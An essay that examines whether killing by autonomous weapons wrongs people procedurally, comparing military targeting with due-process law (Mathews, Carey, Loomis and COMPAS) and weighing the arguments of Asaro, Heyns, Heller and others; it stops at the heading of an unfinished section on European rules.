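# Procedural objections to autonomous targeting and the comparison with automated judicial decisions

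## Autonomous targeting, fair procedure and two reasons to value it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision about each one. Critics object that such weapons may hit civilians, that nobody may be held accountable for the deaths they cause, and that they may make wars easier to start. A separate, procedural objection is that killing by machine is wrong because of how the decision is made, whatever its result. Critics who make this objection often draw a comparison with the courts. Many of us would refuse to let a machine pass a prison sentence even if it erred less often than judges do, and these critics see no reason to hold a decision to kill to a lower procedural standard than a decision to imprison.

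The comparison connects military targeting with the law of fair procedure, two practices that ordinarily have little to do with each other. It also depends on a philosophical distinction about what fair procedure is for.

### The weapon and the targeting cycle

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry on the subject, gives much the same definition and sorts weapons by the human's role. An in-the-loop weapon, such as a pistol, does nothing until a person acts. An on-the-loop weapon does part of the work by itself, but a person can step in. An out-of-the-loop weapon selects and engages targets on its own after someone switches it on. The entry puts in this last class a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area, even though a commander can turn it off. It also includes the US Navy's Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, defensive systems that react far faster than any human supervisor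 could. It acknowledges that the last two classes differ by degree, and that people still dispute the definition. A weapon can be autonomous in this sense without being intelligent or having anything like moral agency.

The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain:

1. Find: sensors or analysts detect something that may be a target.
2. Fix: they establish where it is and what it is.
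3. Track: they keep it in view as it moves.
4. Target: someone, or something, settles that this is to be attacked, and with which weapon.
5. Engage: the weapon fires.
6. Assess: someone checks what the attack did.

The dispute is about the target and engage steps. Automated help with finding, fixing and tracking draws much less protest, and a system counts as autonomous when it carries out the target or the engage step without direct human control. Take an invented case. A drone's software flags a truck, an operator studies the picture for two minutes and approves the strike: a person has decided about that truck. Now suppose that a commander enters an area, a six-hour window and a description of enemy vehicles in the morning, and in the afternoon the drone attacks a truck that fits. The commander made a decision too, but it concerned a class of vehicles and a stretch of road. Nobody decided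 about the truck. (The operator in the first version may have added very little to what the software proposed, and how much a human approval must contain before it counts as a decision is a separate question.)

### What due process consists of

Due process is the legal guarantee that the state will follow fair procedures before it takes a person's life, liberty or property. Its usual elements are notice, a hearing, an impartial decider, reasons and review. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court case that American courts cite most often on due process, a state agency had stopped Eldridge's disability benefits. The procedure open to him included most of these elements.

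The agency first notified a recipient that it was inclined to end the payments and summarised the evidence. The recipient could then answer in writing, add evidence, and have a representative read the whole file, which amounted to a limited hearing on paper. If the agency went ahead, it had to give its reasons. The recipient could then seek a fresh review by the agency, an oral hearing before an administrative law judge, a discretionary appeal, and finally review by the courts.

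In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, a case about parking tickets, Posner (1997) considered whether hearing officers were impartial. The city's Director of Revenue hired them and could fire them at will, and motorists complained that this would bias the officers towards conviction. Posner upheld the arrangement because the officers took no share of the fines and had no quota.

These elements depend on one another. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron examined automated systems that American agencies used to cut off benefits or bar people from flights, and found that some kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Without such a record, an agency can explain little in its notice, so the person affected has little to challenge at a hearing and a court has little to review.

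How much of each element the state owes depends on the case. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court described due process as flexible, with no fixed content. One factor is how much the person stands to lose. Posner observed that a state could not relabel murder as a civil violation and then execute people without the protections of a capital trial, because the punishment is too severe. Much of the procedural objection's initial appeal comes from the thought that if graver losses call for more process, killing should call for the most.

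### Results and the procedures that lead to them

The philosopher John Rawls gave the standard account of how a procedure bears on the justice of its outcome. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in a lexicon of his work, explains it with his examples. In perfect procedural justice, there is a standard for the right result that does not depend on the procedure, and some procedure is sure to meet it. For example, when two people share a cake, one cuts and the other chooses, so each gets at least half by her own estimate. Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard, but no procedure is sure to meet it. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and acquit everyone else, but no set of rules always achieves this. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. In a lottery, there is no particular person who ought to win, and whoever wins a fairly run one wins justly.

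Targeting looks most like the trial. Whether the man on the roof is a fighter or a roofer does not depend on how anyone decided to shoot him, and no known method always gets it right. (A machine that never erred would turn targeting into a case of perfect procedural justice.)

The objection does not depend on targeting being more like the lottery, the only case where the procedure seems to matter for itself. Rawls's three kinds concern what makes an outcome just. They leave open whether a person may also have a claim to the procedure, on some other ground, where the just outcome is a plain matter of fact. Morss, a legal scholar, has argued against Rawls that pure procedural justice is the best model for criminal justice. The objection does not depend on that view, which has a serious drawback. Taken strictly, it means that an innocent person convicted by a faultless trial has no complaint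 of injustice.

A procedure can be valuable for two reasons. It has instrumental value when it makes correct results more likely, as cross-examination does when it exposes a lying witness. It has non-instrumental value when it is worth having apart from its effect on results, for instance because it treats the person as someone owed an answer. We can distinguish the two by asking whether a person who went without a hearing has lost anything if the hearing would not have changed the result.

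The U.S. Supreme Court faced almost exactly that question in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), a case about students whom school officials had suspended without proper hearings. Most of the opinion treats the value of procedure as instrumental. The Court held that procedural rules protect people from mistaken or unjustified losses, not from loss as such. A student who would have been suspended even with a proper hearing therefore could not be compensated for the suspension. Students also had to prove any distress they claimed the missing hearing had caused. But the Court held that students without such proof were still entitled to nominal damages of no more than one dollar, even if their suspensions were justified.

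That dollar is evidence for both views. It shows that American law treats the denial of a hearing as a wrong in itself, whatever the merits of the case. It also shows how little courts award for that wrong when there is no other harm, though nominal damages are a token and I would not read them as a measure of how serious the wrong is. The students' lawyers had appealed to the "feeling of just treatment" that due process gives. This is the least helpful form of the argument for autonomous weapons, because a feeling is one more effect of a procedure, and a person killed by a missile without warning never has the chance to feel fairly or unfairly treated. The objection works only if the missing process wrongs people who never learn that it was missing.

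### The instrumental view in numbers

*Mathews v. Eldridge* contains the best-known statement of the instrumental approach. Eldridge wanted an oral hearing before his payments stopped, and the government offered one only afterwards. To settle what due process required, the U.S. Supreme Court named three factors:

1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
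3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra safeguards would take.

Eldridge lost. The Court reasoned that a recipient who eventually won would get full back payment, that the decision depended mostly on medical reports, which doctors could submit in writing, and that hearings on demand would be costly. Justice Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that in the meantime a lender had foreclosed on the family's home and the Eldridges were sleeping in one bed.

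The Court did not write its factors as a formula, but they lend themselves to one. Call the error rate without the safeguard *p* and the rate with it *q*. Let *L* be the loss that one error inflicts, in money, and *c* the cost of the safeguard for each decision. The safeguard is worth having when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *c*.

A hypothetical agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 5% of them wrong. Hearings would cost $500 per decision and cut the error rate to 3%. They would prevent 200 errors a year at a total cost of $5 million, or $25,000 per error. The agency should hold the hearings if a wrong decision does more than $25,000 of harm, but not if it does less.

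Posner made this kind of calculation in the parking case. The motorists wanted the officer who wrote the ticket to attend the hearing. Posner supposed that attendance would cut the error rate from 5% to 2.5%. The average fine was $55, so the safeguard was worth $55 × 0.025, about $1.38, to an innocent driver. He weighed this against some 134,000 hours of police time a year, the work of 67 full-time officers. He called the figures inexact, "to say the least", but the gap was so wide that precision hardly mattered.

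The same arithmetic has an awkward consequence when the decision-maker improves. Keep the invented agency, keep the $500 hearing, and let the hearing always remove two errors in five:

| Error rate without hearing | Error rate with hearing | Errors avoided in 10,000 decisions | Cost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 200 | $25,000 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 40 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 4 | $1,250,000 |
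| 0% | 0% | 0 | no finite figure |

A safeguard cannot remove more errors than there are, so its benefit per decision cannot exceed *p* × *L*, the probability of an error times the loss it causes. When *p* is zero, the benefit is zero however large the loss, and even a hearing that costs one cent fails the cost-benefit test.

Unless the error rate is zero, though, the test can be quite demanding where lives are at stake. Suppose the loss from one wrongful killing is $10 million. A check that cost $500 per decision and caught every error would then pay for itself if the weapon went wrong more than once in 20,000 decisions. The instrumental view therefore does not justify skipping safeguards for the machines that armies are likely to have, but it cannot support an objection that holds whatever the result.

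Error rates should not be relied on too heavily. In *Mathews* the parties offered rates of reversal on appeal that ran from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted, and the Court treated such statistics as relevant but not controlling. Any error rate, including zero, depends on the standard used to identify errors. Citron adds that the test suits automated systems badly. Hiring an expert to explain how a program works costs far more than any single case is worth, so a court that weighs one case at a time will refuse, even though the same flaw in the code may affect thousands of decisions. This problem lies in how people apply the test, and counting the benefit across all the affected cases would fix it, but would not change the result when the error rate is zero.

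Judges have considered a case in which the risk of error was close to zero. In *Markadonatos v. Village of Woodridge*, an ordinance imposed a booking fee on everyone the police arrested. One judge who disagreed with the majority described its reasoning as follows. Because the fee fell on all arrestees, there was essentially no risk of charging it by mistake, so no procedure was needed. The judge called this circular. The village had made error nearly impossible by letting one officer's decision to arrest determine who owed the fee, and the dispute was about whether that was a fair basis for taking the money. The maker of a weapon could argue in the same way, by defining a "proper target" as whatever fits the system's target description, so that a weapon that follows its description never errs.

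### Mashaw and the dignitary theory

Soon after the Eldridge decision, Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made a more general criticism in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*. He argued that the Court had neglected questions of value, because it had a method for weighing safeguards but no account of what due process is supposed to protect. He proposed that the Court consider the rival theories systematically.

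In a 1981 article and a later book, Mashaw developed one such theory, which he called dignitary. He argued that a decision procedure affects the people who go through it, apart from what it decides, and that this effect bears on whether the decision was legitimate. An agency that hears a claimant and gives reasons the claimant can follow treats that person as having a say in the matter, which it fails to do if it reaches the same correct answer from a file and announces it without explanation. The values he had in mind included equality, participation, privacy and the ability to understand and predict what officials will do.

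This is the main statement of the non-instrumental value of procedure. Unlike the *Mathews* test, it supports a procedural objection even when the result is correct. But respect cannot be measured in units, so the theory, unlike the *Mathews* test, offers no obvious way to decide how much process is enough or when the burden of providing it may override the claim to it. Mashaw also developed the theory for disputes over benefits and licences, where the claimant is present to be heard and is a member of the public whom the agency serves. Enemy soldiers in a firefight have no such relationship with the force attacking them.

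### The objection in numbered form

In the law and ethics of war, status-based targeting means attacking people because they belong to enemy forces, without a finding about what each has done. Conduct-based targeting means attacking a person because of what that person is doing, such as a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. A person is morally liable to be killed if they have lost their right not to be killed, usually because they are responsible for an unjust threat. The legal and moral categories don't always match. An army clerk who has never threatened anyone may be a lawful target by status and yet not be liable. A trial examines what one person did, and only conduct-based targeting depends on a similar question. The law of war also requires precautions before an attack, which an opponent of the objection may regard as all the process that combat calls for.

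Someone who values procedure only as a means to correct results can still oppose autonomous weapons, but the opposition lapses once the machine, without a human check, errs no more than it would with one. The procedural objection is meant to outlast that point. It has four premises, and whoever accepts them all has to accept the conclusion:

1. Before a court imposes a grave loss on someone, it owes that person a fair process, and a correct result does not make up for the lack of one.
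2. A fair process of this kind requires that a human being decide the person's case. A machine alone cannot provide it, however accurate the machine is.
3. A military force owes a process of the same kind to each person whom it sets out to kill in combat.
4. An autonomous weapon system kills people without a human decision about each of them.
5. Therefore killing by an autonomous weapon system wrongs the person it kills, even when that person was a proper target.

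## The argument that justice cannot be automated

Premise 2 of the procedural objection holds that a fair process requires a human decider, however accurate the machine. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, tries to defend this premise in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He proposes a treaty that would forbid taking a life without an informed human decision in each case. Earlier arms treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects, whereas his would regulate how people decide to use weapons.

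His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. No law settles every case in advance. Judges, juries and lawyers have to work out how an abstract rule fits particular facts, and other people review what they decide.
2. Due process is essentially a right to question the rules and the way officials apply them, and to appeal to informed human understanding.
3. Human judgement is therefore constitutive of justice, meaning that it is part of what justice is. Machines may help officials, but they cannot take over the duty to weigh the evidence and reach a view.
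4. So no automated system is an acceptable replacement for a human in deciding a person's rights, whatever level of performance it reaches.
5. A decision to kill overrides the right to life, so the same holds for lethal force.

The move from courts to combat in step 5 is harder to justify than it looks. If due process is a right to question and appeal, a rifleman who shoots an enemy from 300 metres denies it to him just as a drone would. Only the decider's half of the process can carry over, in which a person thinks about the life at stake before taking it. Asaro seems to see this, because when he turns to war, he treats the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants as partly a duty to consider the lives that an attack might end.

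### Three grounds for requiring a human

Asaro relies on three claims that he does not distinguish: that machines cannot interpret law, that someone must be answerable for each killing, and that human judgement is part of what justice is.

To support the claim about interpretation, Asaro contrasts law with chess, where the rules leave nothing to interpret. His main example is the guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross on when a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The act must be likely to cause harm above a certain severity, cause that harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe, and a soldier who applies these tests has to understand what the man is doing and why. Asaro writes that no known system could weigh incompatible readings of a rule and draw insight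 from them, and that building one might well be impossible.

The claim that no known system can attempt this task depends on the state of technology, and it is no longer true. Asaro had in mind machines that learn very little and follow instructions that are almost entirely fixed. By late 2026, widely used language models can set out rival readings of a rule, argue for each, and apply them to new facts. They make mistakes, and people dispute whether they understand what they write.

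A model may reason well from a written description of the man by the road, but a weapon also has to produce that description itself from sensor data, perhaps in smoke or rain, while the enemy tries to deceive it. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, notes that many states still consider it difficult to train systems to recognise people who are wounded, surrendering or no longer fighting. Asaro's claim therefore remains a good reason to distrust many weapons that armies could field today, but it cannot show that no level of performance would ever be enough. His appeal to Citron's work on automated benefits decisions cannot show this either, because bad results from existing systems are evidence about performance.

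The claim about answerability has held up better. Authority to use force passes down the ranks, and each officer who delegates it must still oversee the person who receives it. Asaro concludes that nobody can delegate this authority to a weapon, because a weapon is not a responsible agent. Greater accuracy would not change that. But the claim supports less than he needs. The commander in the earlier example, who sends a drone to attack enemy vehicles within a certain area for six hours, can answer for that order, and a court can try her for it. It would be unfair to blame her for behaviour she could not have foreseen, so answerability does rule out weapons whose users cannot predict or understand them, but it does not require a person to decide about each vehicle.

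Of the three claims, only the constitutive one would justify rejecting a machine no matter how well it performed, but Asaro argues for it least. His stated reason is that a system of justice that applies to humans must rely on human reason. This needs a further premise, because some systems that apply to humans, such as a lottery in which a machine draws the numbers, don't rely on human reason.

### Arbitrary killing and dignity

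Asaro also argues that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that nothing can guarantee this without human control. Whether he is right depends on what "arbitrary" means. Christof Heyns uses the word in its legal sense in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*. He had earlier called on states to suspend the development of these weapons when he was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions. In the article, he divides the subject into two questions, whether machines can do proper targeting and whether they should do it even if they can.

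Human rights law forbids the arbitrary taking of life, and in combat the law of war determines which killings are arbitrary. Attacks on civilians are arbitrary, as are attacks that cause them excessive harm. Heyns does not require perfection of machines, since humans fall well short of it. He imagines a version of the Turing test in which experts try to tell the results of human and machine targeting apart. He would consider a machine capable of proper targeting if it consistently did as well as humans or better, though he would still scrutinise it more closely than an average soldier. On this reading, an accurate machine does not kill arbitrarily, and Asaro's argument from arbitrariness fails.

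Heyns nevertheless opposed full autonomy, even if it would save many lives. He argued that the right to life includes accountability, so a state can violate it by leaving nobody to answer for a wrongful death. He also objected on grounds of dignity. In a 2016 essay, he wrote that a machine that decides whether to use force may treat a person as "an object eligible for mechanized targeting", and he argued that a human should make the decision afresh each time.

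That demand is hard to reconcile with the rule Heyns goes on to defend. He accepts autonomous weapons that remain under "meaningful human control", and he allows that control to lie at the outer edge of the process. For example, when an officer sends a weapon into an area that contains no civilians, he thinks the officer has made the decisions about distinction and proportionality. Asaro would forbid the drone that attacks a truck hours after its commander's order. Heyns might permit it, depending on how much time had passed and how much she controlled. But if her earlier order is enough to respect the truck driver's dignity, then dignity does not require a fresh decision about him, and if it isn't enough, Heyns's rule is too permissive.

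In its 2019 briefing *Targeting people*, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons policy, distinguishes the risk of "targeting the wrong people" from the wrong of "targeting people wrongly". The latter concerns how and why someone becomes a target, and it remains whatever the results. The briefing includes here the complaints that killing by algorithm is unreasoned, unaccountable, unjust and inhumane.

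Not all four complaints are procedural. The complaint about injustice is largely that target profiles may deny civilian men of military age the protection that other civilians get, in which case the system is attacking the wrong people. The complaint about accountability is largely that nobody can explain what current algorithms do, which better engineering might fix. The complaint that the killing is unreasoned is more clearly procedural. The law permits but does not require an attack on a lawful target, so the person in charge can always hold fire. An algorithm that fixes the decision beforehand removes that choice.

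One of the briefing's best procedural points appears elsewhere, in a discussion of how armies might manage risk. If an army clears everyone out of a zone and then lets its weapons attack whoever is found inside, it may make fewer mistakes. But anyone who wanders in then has to show that he is not a target, even though the law presumes that people are civilians in cases of doubt.

### Heller on the idealised human

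In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, attacks these arguments at length. He contends that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. Heller cites decades of psychological research to show that bias, stress and lack of sleep distort human decisions, especially in danger.

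Some of this psychology counts against Asaro's claim about interpretation, that human judgement exceeds "any conceivable system of fixed rules or any computational system". But Asaro also grants that people in the justice system make mistakes, and the psychology does not weaken the constitutive claim, which requires a judge to be human but not to be good at the work.

Heller also argues that applying the law requires less interpretation than critics suppose, because it usually depends on things a soldier can see, such as a uniform, raised hands or a white flag. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even when asleep. This argument is persuasive for status-based targeting but much less so for conduct-based targeting. Heller concedes that conduct-based targeting sometimes requires human judgement, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

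Two further arguments concern premise 4, that an autonomous weapon kills without a human decision about each person. Heller says that machines do not decide anything but carry out targeting rules that people gave them, so when a weapon kills, people have decided to kill. He thereby concedes the premise, because he accepts that those people chose a general class of targets and not the particular ones. The remaining dispute is whether choosing a class of targets is enough.

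Heller's examples on that question are strong. The CAPTOR, a Cold War deep-water mine, detected Soviet submarines by sound and launched a torpedo at any that came within range. Infantry have long fired into places where they only suspect the enemy is hiding. In neither case does anyone make a decision about the particular crew or soldier, and Heller notes that armies have done such things for decades without much ethical objection. Someone who insists on individual decisions can consistently condemn these practices too, but the objection would then apply to a good deal of ordinary warfare as well as to the new weapon.

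*On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) replies that the mine is a poor comparison because AI systems will identify targets by a much broader set of parameters and with more autonomy. It adds that a soldier who fires blindly into a treeline still understands what it means to kill. Neither point fully answers the objection. Broader parameters give the machine more room for error, but they do not change the fact that nobody decided about the submarine's crew. The officer who switches on an autonomous weapon presumably understands killing as well as the soldier does.

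Their answer on the idealised human is better. They say critics do not need to assume that humans are good. They argue that the law of war developed around human agents known to be fallible, and that a machine that cannot grasp what a death means falls outside it. They also object that Heller himself compares real soldiers with an idealised machine. One of his figures, 94.78% accuracy in recognising objects, came from a company that classifies photographs of consumer goods. Another, nearly 95% certainty for a weapon detector, came from a promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels. Even taken at face value, a 5% error rate means 50 mistakes in every 1,000 classifications. Bo adds that armies mostly combine people with machines, and that the comparison may have no baseline without good statistics on human error in targeting.

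In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts the warning about corporate claims and restates his position as conditional, so that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given kind of combat only if it can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as soldiers do. He thinks states may be able to show this soon for combat in the air and at sea, and perhaps never for close fighting in cities. Doubts about the vendors' figures are relevant to when a weapon will meet that condition, but Asaro holds that meeting it would not be enough.

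### The machine as adviser

If a machine did meet Heller's condition, refusing to use it would seem to result in more civilian deaths. Asaro replies that if a system can tell fighters from civilians better than any soldier, the army could just as easily use it to advise soldiers. Civilians would then benefit from the machine's accuracy, and soldiers would still make the targeting decisions.

Heller doubts that the accuracy would survive. People who work with machines sometimes trust them too much, but they also disregard sound advice, and if the machine is accurate the human is likely to be the source of error. How serious this is depends on what the human is allowed to do. Suppose a machine marks 1,000 people as fighters and is wrong about 10 of them. A reviewer can refuse an attack but cannot order one that the machine has not recommended. He refuses 4 of the 10 mistaken attacks and, out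 of undue caution, 50 of the 990 correct ones:

| | Civilians attacked | Fighters attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 990 |
| Machine and reviewer must agree | 6 | 940 |

When the human reviewer and the machine must both agree to an attack, the reviewer cannot add wrongful attacks to those the machine would make. His mistakes let fighters escape, and some of them may go on to kill, but that is a different kind of harm. Delay can also do harm if a bystander walks into the area while he is deciding. Still, Asaro's reply is stronger than Heller allows, provided that the human has only a veto. An adviser does not offer the same protection if the soldier may shoot against the advice.

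Some fights, however, leave no time for advice. The usual examples are defences such as Phalanx and Iron Dome, which mainly shoot at incoming missiles and rockets. Asaro is willing to discuss exemptions for missile defence, so a harder case is a car that drives towards a checkpoint at 60 km/h. At 200 metres, the car is 12 seconds away. If software needs 3 seconds to judge whether it carries a bomb, the guard has 9 seconds to read the warning, think and act. At 50 metres, the car is 3 seconds away, and the warning comes too late. Asaro himself accepts that a person who has no time to deliberate may be no better than an automaton, so a guard pressing a button by reflex would not satisfy him either.

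In that case, Asaro has to choose between letting the guard rely on his own worse judgement, so that more innocent drivers or more guards die, and letting the machine fire by itself under a rule that someone set earlier. His principle commits him to letting the guard decide. He may think the additional deaths are acceptable, but he can no longer say that an adviser makes the choice unnecessary.

Cases in which a threat leaves no time for careful review are fewer than talk of the speed of modern war suggests. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that people using the US targeting system Project Maven could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Bo cites a source who said that he would spend about 20 seconds on each person marked by Lavender, an Israeli system that nominates targets. The speed of an incoming car limits the time for review, but an army working through a list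 of names could review each one more carefully if it employed more reviewers or attacked fewer people.

### Whether the constitutive claim is circular

The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who oppose a ban, wrote that the moral objection to removing humans ultimately rests on a principle that "one either accepts or does not". Heller says much the same of every objection that disregards consequences. Asaro answers that his principle has support in the law of war and the structure of due process, where it is already implicit.

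One way to test this is to remove the word "human" from Asaro's premises. He defines due process partly as a right to appeal to *human* understanding. It follows that a machine cannot provide due process, but nobody who doubted that conclusion would accept the definition. Without the word, we have a right to question the rules and to appeal to informed understanding. Whether a machine can respond to such an appeal depends on what machines can do, which may change. The word "arbitrary" raises the same problem. An accurate machine need not kill arbitrarily if the word means "contrary to law". If it means "without human judgement", Asaro's claim is true by definition and gives a doubter no reason to accept it.

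Asaro's appeal to existing law helps his argument a little, because the law of war addresses human beings and expects them to exercise judgement. But the drafters of the Geneva Conventions in 1949 and the additional protocols in 1977 had only human soldiers to write for, so their wording is weak evidence that they meant to exclude machines. Even if Asaro has read the law correctly, we would still need a reason for it to keep requiring human judgement once machines do better.

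Heller's position also depends on a moral premise. He says that his view, unlike his critics', is falsifiable. This is true of his forecast about machines, but not of his standard for judging them, which is that war should cause as few civilian casualties and as little unnecessary suffering as possible. No casualty figures could show that nothing else matters. Asaro is therefore no more at fault than Heller for starting from a principle that data cannot confirm, but he offers very little argument for it.

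Constitutive claims can be correct. Jurors, for example, are part of what a jury trial is, so no machine could conduct one without them. But we need a further reason to think that defendants ought to have juries, such as the power of ordinary citizens to refuse to convict under a bad law. Asaro likewise needs to identify something that a person loses when a machine applies the same rules with fewer mistakes.

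The best candidate in this literature is the discretion to hold fire, which Article 36 emphasises. A soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy may also spare him, for a reason nobody had thought of. Programmers can tell a weapon to hold back in situations they foresee, or to fire only when fired upon, but they cannot list every such reason. This argument is not circular, because it identifies a chance the target has lost. Heller replies that anger and prejudice come with compassion, and that sparing a lawful target can make war less humane in the end. The procedural objection faces a further problem. If the chance of mercy matters because it sometimes saves a life, its value is instrumental, and an army could compare it with the lives a more accurate machine would save. To support premise 2, the chance would have to matter even to someone whom no soldier would have spared.

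## What automated sentencing has shown in law and in experiments

Those who make the comparison with the courts assume that the law, and most people, would reject sentencing by machine. Courts have had few chances to rule on this. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that no jurisdiction had yet let an algorithm alone decide guilt, and that American criminal courts used such systems only for advice. The available evidence consists of rulings on how far an official may rely on a machine's output, and experiments in which people rate imaginary machine judges.

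### How a risk score enters a sentence

The best-known American ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped three charges related to the shooting, though the judge could still consider them.

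The judge then ordered a presentence report, which describes an offender's history and circumstances. It came with a printout from COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe, which Wisconsin's Department of Corrections used to plan supervision and treatment. A COMPAS score reaches a judge in four steps:

1. An official enters information from the offender's criminal file and from an interview. Loomis's printout listed 21 questions with answers, such as how many times police had arrested him (12).
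2. The program compares the offender with data about a group of people who have similar histories.
3. It prints three bars on a scale from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general, and of violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three.
4. The judge reads the bars alongside the rest of the report and decides on a sentence.

Northpointe treats the weights in the second step as a trade secret. A defence expert testified that the judge could not even tell whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

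The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The prosecutor cited them anyway as factors in "determining the appropriate sentence". The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and the risk scores. He imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision after release.

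### Loomis's three complaints

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because its workings were secret, it relied on data about other people, and it factored in his gender.

The complaint about secrecy relied on the right to a sentence based on accurate information. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court found a denial of due process because a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on the basis of a report that the defence never saw in full. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought Loomis was better off than Gardner because he had the same printout as the judge, could correct any wrong answer among the 21, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be mistaken.

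I find this reply weak. Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests without knowing whether the twelfth had raised his score by a tenth of a point or by three points. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process rights. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court itself did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how it worked and received few answers, yet the majority refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

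The objection to group data was that a sentence should depend on the charges and the defendant's own character. The court partly agreed, accepting that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. According to the Department of Corrections, a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested early in life and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court said that a sentence would raise due process problems if such a score were the determinative factor, but that a judge who weighs the score together with facts about the defendant can still reach an individualised sentence.

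This complaint is the one most relevant to weapons, because a target description also lists traits that many people share. Individualised evidence, by contrast, is about one particular person, but the difference can be overstated. A judge who thinks that a man with 12 arrests will probably offend again is also generalising from other people, only less systematically. The judge can, however, consider what makes this man unlike the others. The Department of Corrections expects its staff to disagree with a computed score in about 10% of cases for such reasons.

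The two sides disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis believed it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it compared each offender with others of the same gender. The court held that either way the practice made the scores more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on gender.

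Loomis had tried to argue that accuracy was irrelevant. He cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21, even though officials had statistics about young men and drinking. The Wisconsin court set the case aside because it concerned equal protection, a claim Loomis had not made. *Craig* still shows that American law sometimes rejects a statistically sound ground for treating someone worse. But a human official had relied on that ground, so the case does not help show that the decider must be human.

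### The conditions the court set

Loomis lost. The court held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, within limits. The judge may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that includes a score must carry a written warning on five points:

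- Northpointe keeps the weights secret.
- The scores rest on group data.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody had yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population.
- Its makers designed it for corrections staff and not for sentencing.

It is hard to say how much these limits allow a score to influence a sentence. The sentencing judge listed the risk scores among his reasons for refusing probation, but later said he would have passed the same sentence without them. The higher court accepted this, so under its ruling a judge can clearly use a score that does not change the sentence.

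On a more generous reading, the other factors must be enough to justify the sentence but need not compel it. Suppose a burglar's record would reasonably support either probation or a year in prison, and a high score tips the judge towards prison. The record independently supports the sentence, but the score has determined whether the burglar goes to prison, which the court says it may not do. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify this by writing that judges may *consider* COMPAS but may not *rely* on it. That distinction rules out handing the decision over to the program, but it does not settle whether the judge may use the score in the burglar's case.

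The ruling is also poor evidence about a machine that errs less often than people do, which is the kind critics of autonomous weapons have in mind. The opinions cited studies with conflicting findings on how well COMPAS worked. A New York study found it 71% accurate. A 2007 review for California's prison service found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study for the same service found that the general score met the conventional standard and the violence score did not. Another study found that four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) predicted new arrests just as well. An analysis of Broward County, Florida, by the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones, a finding that Northpointe disputed. A court could have purely instrumental grounds for refusing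 to let such a tool decide anything, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court expected that better tools might remove its concerns.

A sentence is meant to deter, rehabilitate, punish and keep dangerous people away from others, whereas the risk-assessment program COMPAS estimates only the risk of reoffending and the need for treatment. Even a program that predicted reoffending perfectly could not determine how many years a bank robber deserves. To say that a machine errs less than judges, we need a standard for the correct sentence, and people disagree about what that standard is. Some of our reluctance to accept machine sentencing may come from this disagreement rather than from concerns about procedure. That part of the reluctance would not carry over to a weapon that has to tell an enemy truck from a civilian one, because which kind of truck it is is a matter of fact.

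### The European rules

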